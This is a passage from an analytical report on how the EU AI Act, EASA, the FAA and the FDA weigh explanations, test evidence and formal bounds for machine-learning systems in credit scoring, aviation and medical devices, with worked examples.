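An engineer could try to prove that an error of up to €500 in a particular applicant's stated income would not change a credit model's decision. The standard describes how to do this, but others must decide whether €500 is enough. It is also not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. A provider can still include the proof in its technical file, because Annex IV requires providers that apply no harmonised standards to list the other standards they used.

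### The new dates

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, whose uses are listed in Annex III, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for systems embedded in products a year later. In July 2026, the EU postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation's recitals attribute the postponement to late standards and guidance, and to member states' delay in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

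A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The design-change rule fits machines better than learned systems, because retraining a network on new data can change how the system behaves while leaving its architecture the same, and it is unclear whether that counts as a change of design.

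### Explaining a decision to the person affected

The strongest duties to explain arise after a system has made or influenced a decision. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers almost all Annex III uses, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful.

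EU data-protection law already contained a similar right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and lets them contest many of the decisions it allows. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be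 enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

The Court thus accepted something close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017. Its words "actually applied" also make an explanation's faithfulness to the real procedure a legal matter. A simple model that imitates the real one could give customers an intelligible explanation of a procedure that was never applied to them. A counterfactual is easier to verify, since anyone with access to the model can enter the changed data and see whether the result changes.

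Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and an article from the AlgoSoc research programme argues that it therefore remains secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 does add an important group of cases to the solely automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, such as when a loan officer looks at a score and then decides. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

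It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 amendment kept the article's starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so it does not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 before then.

### A credit-scoring model

Suppose a company sells banks a neural network that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. Credit scoring falls under point 5 of Annex III, so the company assesses the system itself. Its technical file would contain:

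- the purpose, version and hardware, with the instructions for the banks
- the network's general logic, what it optimises, and the reasons for the main design choices
- the source of the loan records, how the company selected and cleaned them, and how it defined a default
- the thresholds it set in advance, for example that the network may wrongly reject at most 10% of reliable borrowers in any age group
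- signed test reports with the accuracy overall and for each relevant group, and the reasons for choosing those metrics
- results for missing or mistyped data, and the measures against manipulation
- what a loan officer sees beside the score, and how the officer can overrule it
- the risk analysis, and a plan for comparing predicted defaults with actual ones after the sale
- the standards applied and the signed declaration of conformity

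The company chose the 10% figure itself, and the Act would allow 5% or 20% if the company could defend it as appropriate. The file also doesn't have to include a robustness bound or an explanation of any single score. The company would still be wise to supply a tool for explaining individual scores, because the banks will have to answer applicants.

The company enters the system in an EU database, keeps the file for ten years and provides it to any authority that asks. No authority has to read it before the banks start using the model. This matters because ordinary tests cannot reveal a gap in credit data. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the records contain no outcomes for the applicants it turned down. If banks have long refused some group of reliable borrowers, the network may give them low scores and still do well on every test in the file. A careful outsider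 could notice the gap by reading how the company selected its data.

A bank might tell a rejected applicant that its network would have accepted her with two fewer missed payments. She can then check her payment record and dispute any mistake in it, but this explanation doesn't tell her whether the network underrates people like her.

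## What aviation regulators ask of machine learning

Aviation regulators rely mainly on test results, records of the training data and a controlled development process. So far they keep learned components out of functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft. EASA also asks for explanations. Neither EASA nor the FAA requires a proof that covers every input, but applicants may offer one as evidence.

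EASA writes general objectives first and then applies them to products, while the FAA starts with a particular product, agrees on the evidence with its maker, and leaves general standards for later. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that makers may have to prepare their evidence twice if the two authorities do not converge. They think the extra cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

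### EASA's concept papers

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021 and a longer version, Concept Paper Issue 02, in March 2024. EASA calls the 283-page document a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The objectives are not binding by themselves, but EASA can include them in the conditions for a particular certification project, and has done so for several manufacturers.

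EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have, and Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2. The descriptions below follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous essay on EASA's latest draft.

| AI level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Sharpens what the person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
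| 2A | Acts automatically to help the person reach a goal | Can override it at any moment |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Can override it at any moment |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Has no part in the operation |

The Collins network that recommends a cruise altitude would be Level 1B. These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to D, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. A system that only advises the pilot can still have a high assurance level if bad advice could cause a crash.

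EASA groups its objectives into four building blocks. In the trustworthiness analysis, the applicant describes the system and assesses its safety, security and ethics. AI assurance covers the learning process and the technical explanations, while human factors covers how people work with the system. AI safety risk mitigation addresses the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain the model.

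### Learning assurance

Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample of data will perform adequately on unseen operational data. Conventional assurance concentrates on requirements and code. EASA therefore wanted to shift the effort to the data and the learning, an approach it called learning assurance. This aims to establish, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the component performs as required, generalises and is robust.

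Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. They refine the requirements on the way down and verify the product against them on the way up. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. A company that wanted approval for a camera network that warns pilots of nearby aircraft would go through roughly these steps:

1. It writes the requirements for the network and its operational design domain, such as daylight, a minimum visibility and a range of distances.
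2. It sets quality requirements for the images and labels, including completeness and accuracy, and checks the data against them (objectives DM-07 and DM-08).
3. It trains the network and records the data, tools and settings, so that an auditor can trace how each version came about.
4. It measures performance on independent data that reflect operational conditions (LM-02 and LM-05), and states quantifiable bounds on how well the network generalises (LM-04).
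5. It converts the network into a form that runs on aircraft hardware, and shows that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour (LM-06).
6. It tests the complete system against the original requirements.

The conversion needs its own check because companies train networks on powerful computers with software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft. The onboard computer might store each weight with fewer digits, for example, and small rounding differences could make the network miss an aircraft it detected before the conversion. If the company later changes the hardware or development tools, it has to work out which objectives the change affects and show again that it meets them.

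EASA also wants applicants to identify the training environment. Applicants must qualify it (show that its tools are dependable) only if they want the training process to count as evidence (LM-03). EASA prefers that they rely on this evidence as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen network that will fly.

### Bounds on errors in unseen cases

Objective LM-04 comes closest to requiring a formal guarantee. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new cases than on the cases already measured, and it holds with a stated probability. Statisticians have a simple one for a model tested on n independent cases that played no part in training. If the model was wrong on a share ê of them, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate e satisfies

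e ≤ ê + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 10,000 test images and 99% confidence, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. If the network misses the other aircraft in 2% of the test images, its true miss rate is at most 3.5%.

This formula does not work for the training images, because training adjusted the weights to fit them. The simplest repair is to make the bound hold at once for every network that training could have produced. If there are N of them and ê is now the error on the training images, the bound becomes

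e ≤ ê + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

AVSI's teaching example has 102 weights. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, N is 2³²⁶⁴, and 10,000 training images give a margin of 34 percentage points. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 5 million images. For a network with a million weights, 10,000 images give a margin far above 100%, so the authority learns nothing from it. Researchers have much sharper bounds but usually find it hard to make them useful for large networks.

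Most of the evidence for LM-04 will probably come from testing. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine tests on varied and difficult data with theoretical analysis, such as measures of a model's complexity or guarantees of its robustness. EASA also commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. The project aimed to find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report.

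Both formulas assume that cases are drawn independently from the conditions of use and, like conformal prediction, bound only the average error rate. A network with a miss rate of 3.5% might still miss nearly every small aircraft seen against a city if such views are rare in the data.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time. It distinguishes two forms of explainability.

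Development explainability gives engineers, certification staff and accident investigators the technical information they need to find faults, justify the model's behaviour and reconstruct what happened. EASA therefore links explanations to data recording, which also lets the maker monitor the system in service. If the aircraft-detection network missed another aircraft, investigators would want the camera images and the network's outputs from that moment. They could then apply an explanation method to the images.

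Operational explainability serves pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users, who have to interpret an output quickly. When a neural network detects another aircraft, a full account of the network would be useless to a pilot in flight. A box around the aircraft and an indication of how certain the network is would give the pilot enough to act on, and the pilot could look out of the window to check. Neither the box nor the indication would explain how the network recognised the aircraft.

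It is unclear how much EASA will insist on the difference. Its definition concerns how the results came about, but when EASA (2026) described its framework to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, it referred to the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. A maker could provide much of that information in a good manual and a clear display, without examining the network's internal workings.

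To explain a learned system, makers can choose a more readable model, add heat maps or extract approximate rules from the network. These methods differ greatly in how faithfully they represent the system's actual workings, and a means of compliance would need to state how an applicant shows that its explanations are reliable.

### When the black box stays shut

EASA allows for the possibility that explanations will fall short. In 2021 it spoke of opening the black box only "as much as practicable". Where that is not enough, the applicant must carry out AI safety risk mitigation, which means identifying the remaining risk and reducing it by other means, such as a run-time monitor and a conventional fallback.

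This makes EASA's position more permissive than its emphasis on explanations suggests. A maker could get approval for a network that nobody fully understands if it tested well and the surrounding system limited the damage from its errors. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues for a stricter rule in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*: systems whose decision-making people cannot understand or track are unsuitable for use on board, in safety systems, in air traffic control or in maintenance. Taken literally, this rule would exclude most camera-based networks, including ones that notice traffic a pilot has missed.

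EASA's firmest limit is that it will at first accept machine learning only in components less critical than assurance levels A and B. The makers must also have trained these components offline on labelled examples. A learned component must meet the full rigour of its own assurance level, and its maker cannot claim a less demanding level merely because the component is a small part of a larger system.

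Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of operational experience and of accepted assurance techniques. The amount of testing required also supports a limit. On a large aircraft, a major failure should occur less than once per 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one less than once per 10 million. If a learned component could cause the failure by itself, its maker would need about 300,000 hours without a failure to support the first figure with 95% confidence, and 30 million hours for the second. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need one year to collect the evidence for a level C component and a century for level B.

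### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They set general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, along with acceptable means of compliance. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits the criticality of AI systems and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. A maker can retrain a model offline but must introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

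Some manufacturers would like to update trained models without full recertification. In the panel discussion Evans covered, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation imagined makers doing this periodically, but he said that regulators and industry still had to define how. A retrained network may do better on average and still fail on a case the old one handled, so a regulator that allowed such updates would need a good way to compare the two versions.

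AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes NPA 2025-07 as the first part of a two-stage proposal. EASA planned to publish a second notice in 2026 to connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each area of aviation. EASA's July 2026 list of consultations gives 10 March as the closing date for comments on the first notice and does not include the second. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to those comments and that the second notice was still to come.

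This rulemaking follows from Article 108 of the EU AI Act. The article amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's framework law on aviation safety, and requires aviation rules to take the Act's high-risk duties into account. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains them. The maker of the aircraft-detection network would therefore deal with EASA's specifications and certification staff, not with the Act's own conformity assessment.

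The EU Council gave final approval to the Act's 2026 amendment in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment postpones the duties for AI in products, which probably gives EASA some more time. It does not set the date by which aircraft makers must comply, because their duties will come from the aviation rules that EASA has not finished.

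On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, the last issue planned under its current roadmap. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be at a distance or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA's consultation page still listed the document as a proposal in early December.

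According to mefby, the draft's goal is to bound and manage uncertainty, since nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. Engineers cannot trace an output to a written rule, so they would instead show that it arose under conditions the system was designed for. This is weaker evidence than traceability, because a model can still be wrong under those conditions.

The essay also describes a new credit for net safety benefit. If a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one, though not where a failure could be catastrophic. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a failure could cause but given no credit for accidents prevented. The change brings aviation a little closer to London's argument about medicines, that a black box can be worth using if people do better with it. Makers could gather evidence of the benefit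 in shadow operations, where a system runs during real flights without affecting them. But such a trial cannot show how pilots would react to the system's advice, so it may overestimate or underestimate the benefit.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA began formal work on machine learning around 2022 through technical meetings with industry. It published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It intends to use existing certification processes wherever they work and to begin with low-risk functions. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. Like EASA, the FAA will at first approve only models that do not learn in service. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the designers and developers.

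If existing methods do not fit a product, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper, which records a certification question and the agreed way to resolve it. Collins Aerospace used one for its cruise-altitude network. The company chose this function because it was modest. Kyle Ford of Collins said it gave aircraft no new capability and was meant to test the certification path itself. Because the function was level D, Collins and the FAA could also work out the new kinds of evidence without putting flights at serious risk.

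Collins began with a white paper that covered three subjects:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and did its job as an advisory function

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The network had to meet the full requirements even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software. The agreement covers only the method, so the maker still has to produce the evidence for the equipment it wants to sell before that equipment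 can be approved.

The case also had an advantage that many learned systems lack, because Collins can presumably use the conventional algorithm to calculate the right answer for any number of flights. A program could compare the learned system's answers with the algorithm's on 3 million cases without anyone labelling them. The maker of the aircraft-detection network has no such algorithm, so somebody has to photograph real aircraft in the right conditions and confirm where they were.

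### Six characteristics of a trained model

The FAA has told manufacturers which characteristics of a trained model it considers important. Applicants should set requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The right-hand column shows how this could apply to the cruise-altitude network.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Difference from the conventional algorithm's altitudes |
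| Behaviour | The outputs both inside and outside the operational design domain | Recommendations for normal and for impossible aircraft weights |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Average error on flights absent from the training data |
| Confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | A range that should contain the best altitude |
| Sensitivity | How far an output moves when an input changes | Change in altitude for a small change in wind |
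| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Coverage of every combination of weight, wind and temperature |

None of the six is an explanation, and most can be measured without understanding the network. An applicant could even prove a limit on sensitivity with a robustness bound, a kind of property that EASA and Collins have studied together. In its roadmap, the FAA expects people to be able to understand or oversee an AI system's decisions, but a pilot can oversee a recommendation without knowing how the network calculated it.

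An applicant could report all six characteristics on the list and still miss a fault that the data share with the model, a weakness that explanations might remedy. The FAA counts an output as intended behaviour if the input lies inside the operational design domain, and judges precision by agreement with the data. The pneumonia model would do well on both counts, because patients with asthma were inside its domain and its low estimates of their risk agreed with the records.

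The FAA is also sponsoring research on more critical functions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the Overarching Properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. An aircraft might need such a system if its pilots were incapacitated. Neural networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a conventional flight management system steers the aircraft.

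An earlier argument by the same group covered only a level D function. The new one assumes level A, so the group has to connect each network's behaviour to hazards for the whole aircraft. The report also gives examples of requirements that limit the risk from a black-box component. It is not FAA policy, and the group considers its argument a foundation that needs further work. But it suggests how an applicant might one day propose a level A system without inspecting every weight, by arguing that the rest of the aircraft can tolerate the networks' errors.

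### The joint standard and the FAA's objection

An industry standard that both authorities accept would spare manufacturers from preparing separate evidence for each. DO-178C already does this for conventional software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a counterpart for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

The draft treats a model and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit, the machine learning constituent. Developers follow a W-shaped process for this unit, much like EASA's, and keep using existing standards for the software and hardware that run it. They must then check the model again inside the complete system, because tests of the separate parts cannot show that the model still behaves as it did after training.

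SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, sets out the limits of the first edition. The first edition covers only models trained offline on labelled examples, and it may not be used where the hazard assessment requires a level above C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The edition also leaves out information security and human factors, so it will not specify what explanations a pilot should get.

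The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished model. This is a strong objection, because a record of good process is weaker evidence when reviewers cannot also read the model. Two teams could follow every step correctly and still produce networks that fail on different inputs, so someone has to measure the network that will be used in flight.

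But measurements of the finished model depend on the test data, and a reviewer can judge that data only by knowing how the developers collected it. The FAA's own list includes data completeness, which depends partly on process. The committee calls its approach performance-based and requires developers to set performance requirements for the system. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about emphasis, and an applicant would be wise to prepare evidence about both the development process and the finished model's performance.

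EASA is worried about the schedule because it wants to use the standard in its own rulemaking. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation that August, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. It is unclear whether the committee met that schedule. A later edition should cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

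It is also unclear whether EASA has approved a first product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the probable candidates were systems that warn pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by traffic detection. But EASA's September 2026 account of its work for the Asian and Pacific authorities lists only guidance, research and proposed rules, with no approved product.

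## What medical device regulators ask of machine learning

Medical device regulators rely mainly on measured performance for a stated use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand devices that contain learned systems, and has far more experience with them than the aviation authorities do. It doesn't ask for proofs, and it treats explanations of single outputs as optional. Explanations matter most in a rule about which software counts as a medical device.

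### Routes to the US market

A maker can bring a device to the US market in three main ways:

- For 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.
- De Novo classification is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The FDA can set special controls, which later devices of the same kind must also meet.
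- Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the maker has to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route. The predicate can be a device without AI if it has the same intended use and the new device raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

### What a submission should contain

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance the FDA issued in January 2025, gives the fullest account of the evidence the agency wants. It builds on two sets of principles the agency developed with the Canadian and British regulators, one on good machine learning practice and one on transparency. Its recommendations would not be binding even if finalized, and manufacturers can propose other ways to meet the law.

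The final version of the FDA's AI guidance is late. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as a lower priority. In April 2026, MedTech Dive (2026) reported that Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device centre, still planned to issue it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it was still a draft in October, when the FDA made it a top priority for the next twelve months. The FDA is handling generative AI separately and has asked for public comment on how to regulate it (FDA, 2026).

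For the chest X-ray classifier, the draft would lead to a submission like this:

| Part | What the maker would supply |
|---|---|
| Data | Hospitals, dates, X-ray machines and patients, and how radiologists settled the correct labels |
| Model | Architecture, inputs, training method and the choice of thresholds |
| Validation | A study plan fixed in advance, with results overall and by subgroup |
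| Labelling | What the score means, how accurate it is, compatible machines and known limitations |
| Monitoring | A plan for noticing and correcting a fall in accuracy after the sale |
| Public summary | The main facts about the device, perhaps on a model card (a short standard description) |

The model description should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. The FDA can learn from it how the manufacturer produced the network, but not why the network gives a particular X-ray a high score.

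The FDA therefore depends heavily on the test data. Developers must not see it during training, and it should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. At least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. The draft warns that a network can learn to recognise a scanner, or the ruler that doctors place beside a melanoma, and that testers will struggle to notice if the test images share the same flaw. Testing on data from new hospitals is a good way to catch such shortcuts, because those hospitals may mark their images differently. It would not have exposed the asthma pattern, which arose from common medical practice.

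For devices that help doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors working with and without the device. This partly answers the objection that accurate outputs do not guarantee good decisions. The FDA also recommends repeated measurements of the same patient where practical, to see how much the output varies between operators and machines. These measurements are the experimental counterpart of a robustness bound, but they cover only variation that occurs in practice, such as a slightly different camera angle.

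The draft also describes a way to inflate a score. Suppose a skin-disease app correctly classifies 95% of 900 easy photographs and 50% of 100 hard ones, for an overall score of 90.5%. If its maker adds a quality filter that rejects all the hard photographs, the score rises to 95% even though the diagnostic model hasn't changed. The FDA wants makers to report the rejected cases and recalculate the score counting them all as errors, which gives 85.5% in this example.

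Monitoring after sale is a weaker part of the scheme. The FDA acknowledges that testing before sale may not control every risk, because patients, diseases and equipment change. It can make a monitoring plan a condition of premarket approval or a special control for a De Novo device. But it generally doesn't require one for a 510(k), the route most AI devices take, unless a special control already requires it. Makers on every route must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

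In the draft, the FDA offers little support for explanations as evidence. It says heat maps and similar tools can be valuable, but warns that they could "significantly mislead users" and should themselves be tested. It also concedes that fully explaining the basis of a deep neural network's recommendations to a user may not be feasible. It treats this as a risk for the maker to control through design, labelling and user tests, and does not bar such networks from the market.

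### The FDA's own example

The draft includes a fictitious 510(k) summary for a neural network that screens for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall, using a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG). The maker tested the network on the records of 25,000 patients from five US health systems, checking its results against an ultrasound scan of each patient's heart.

The maker set two pass marks. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be at least 75% for sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the device finds) and at least 50% for positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct).

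| | Disease X | No Disease X |
|---|---|---|
| Device positive | 4,200 | 3,400 |
| Device negative | 800 | 16,600 |

Sensitivity was 84% (interval 82.9% to 85%) and positive predictive value was 55.3% (interval 54.1% to 56.4%), so the device passed both tests. Among 1,000 such patients, it would find 168 of the 200 who have the disease and wrongly flag 136 of the 800 who do not.

These results depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. One in five people in the study had Disease X. In a clinic where only one in twenty had it, 50 of every 1,000 patients would be sick. The device would find 42 of them and wrongly flag about 162 healthy patients, so only about a fifth of its positive results would be correct. Its sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged, but it would fall far short of the second pass mark.

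The subgroup results are also less informative than they look. The summary reports a sensitivity of 83.6% for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, who make up 0.3% of the sample, or 75 people, of whom perhaps 15 have the disease. If the device detected 13 of those 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 98%. The FDA doesn't expect makers to test enough patients to draw a firm conclusion about a subgroup unless they make a specific claim about it.

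Even the comparison with the predicate needs care. In the example, the new device has a sensitivity of 87% and the predicate 82%, but the 87% comes from data the maker used during development. On the independent test data, the new device's lead shrinks from five percentage points to two.

The example does not specify which ECG features the network uses to identify Disease X. A reviewer could accept the device without knowing this, because the evidence for it is the 25,000 results.

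### The evidence behind authorised devices

There is less evidence on record for devices already on the market than for this example. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examines the public summaries of 903 AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), and for another 218 (24%) they stated that the maker had done none. Of those 505 devices, 193 had a retrospective study, which uses existing records. Only 41 had a prospective study, and 12 had a randomised trial. Fewer than a third of the 505 had results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age group.

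The public summaries may omit evidence that makers submitted to the FDA. Some devices also need no clinical study. For software that only sharpens images, for example, laboratory measurements may be enough. But hospitals have to choose devices using the public information, and many can't tell from it whether a device will work for their patients.

In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, each using images from one of three US hospital sites, and tested them on images from the other sites. The networks performed worse on images from a new site, so testing them only at the original hospital would have overstated their performance. The paper also examined 130 authorised devices and found that 126 had been evaluated only in retrospective studies.

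These findings weaken the claim that performance data already protect patients. London defended black boxes on the assumption that they would be tested in realistic trials of a specific task, and few makers seem to have run such trials. Without them, explanations are more useful, because a doctor who has no evidence from comparable patients has little else with which to judge an output. But the findings do not show that explanations would protect patients better than performance data, since the most direct remedy for missing trials is to require them.

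### When an explanation removes the need for review

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device, so its maker needs no authorisation from the FDA. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic instrument.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
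3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read these criteria narrowly. It treated software as a device if the software gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or supported a decision too urgent for anyone to review. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommended a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the studies that validated it.

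A new version replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*). The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the software is still legally a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says this policy does not cover tools that analyse the underlying image, or tools that base a diagnostic recommendation on information from outside "well-understood and accepted sources".

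Consider two programs that advise doctors on whether to admit a patient with pneumonia. Both use only the patient's written record.

The first program applies a published guideline. It suggests either admission or close follow-up at home, lists the findings that support each option, such as confusion, low blood pressure and age, and links to the guideline. A doctor can check every step against the patient and the guideline. This program probably meets all four criteria, and its maker could sell it without FDA review.

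The second program is a neural network trained on hospital records. It offers the same two options, ranks admission first, and gives no reasons. The doctor can accept or reject the advice but can't review its basis, so the program fails the fourth criterion and is a device. The maker could add a description of the network and its training data, and argue that this gives the doctor enough of a basis to review. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the FDA's draft on AI devices, in which the agency concedes that users of such networks may be unable to verify recommendations independently.

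The chest X-ray classifier fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, and no explanation of its output, however clear, would change that.

Caruana's additive pneumonia model lies between the two programs. A doctor can read its curves, but they come from one set of hospital records rather than an accepted medical source, so a maker who relied on readability alone would risk failing the test. Strictness is sensible here because a busy doctor looking at one patient might not notice an error like the asthma pattern.

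The exemption lets an explanation replace the authority's review, whereas most proposals treat explanations as additional evidence for the authority to examine. The exemption assumes that a doctor who can check the advice will do so. Experiments could test whether explanations help doctors catch errors, but makers aren't required to run any.

### Changes approved in advance

Retraining can improve a network, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has let makers avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without another submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on these plans for AI devices and applies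 to all three routes to market.

A plan has three parts. For the chest X-ray classifier, with invented figures, they might look like this:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker will retrain the network on new X-rays so that it finds more collapsed lungs, and will make it work with two more types of X-ray machine.
- **Modification protocol.** The maker will test each new version on unseen images that include 1,000 collapsed lungs. It will release the version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 90%, and specificity has not fallen by more than one percentage point. It will update the labelling and return to the old version if accuracy drops in use.
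- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, for example that images from a new hospital could make the network worse for patients elsewhere, and explains how the protocol limits those risks.

If a new version finds 920 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity is 92% and the interval starts at about 90.3%, so it passes this test. If it finds 910, the interval starts at about 89.2% and the maker can't release it.

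The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier version of the guidance, gives examples of changes that such a plan does and does not cover. In one, software examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The maker may retrain it to find more of them and extend it to new X-ray machines, because the plan covers both changes. The maker then discovers that the network can also learn to detect collapsed lungs, but adding this function requires a new submission, even though the function is as accurate as the original one. A maker who pursues the plan's goals by a different method may also need a new submission. In another example, the maker of ventilator software has to replace the agreed standard of correctness, so the plan does not cover that change.

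The guidance also covers models that update automatically, which aviation regulators exclude for now. A competitor that uses the classifier as a predicate must compare its device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a version the maker changed under the plan. This guards against gradual decline from one product to the next.

An acceptance threshold is much weaker than a formal guarantee. Suppose the old network found 900 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs and the new one finds 920. The new network may find 60 extra cases but miss 40 that the old one found, and it would still pass because the threshold applies only to the total. A guarantee that the new network never misses a case the old one found would protect those 40 patients, but nobody can specify that property precisely enough to prove it.

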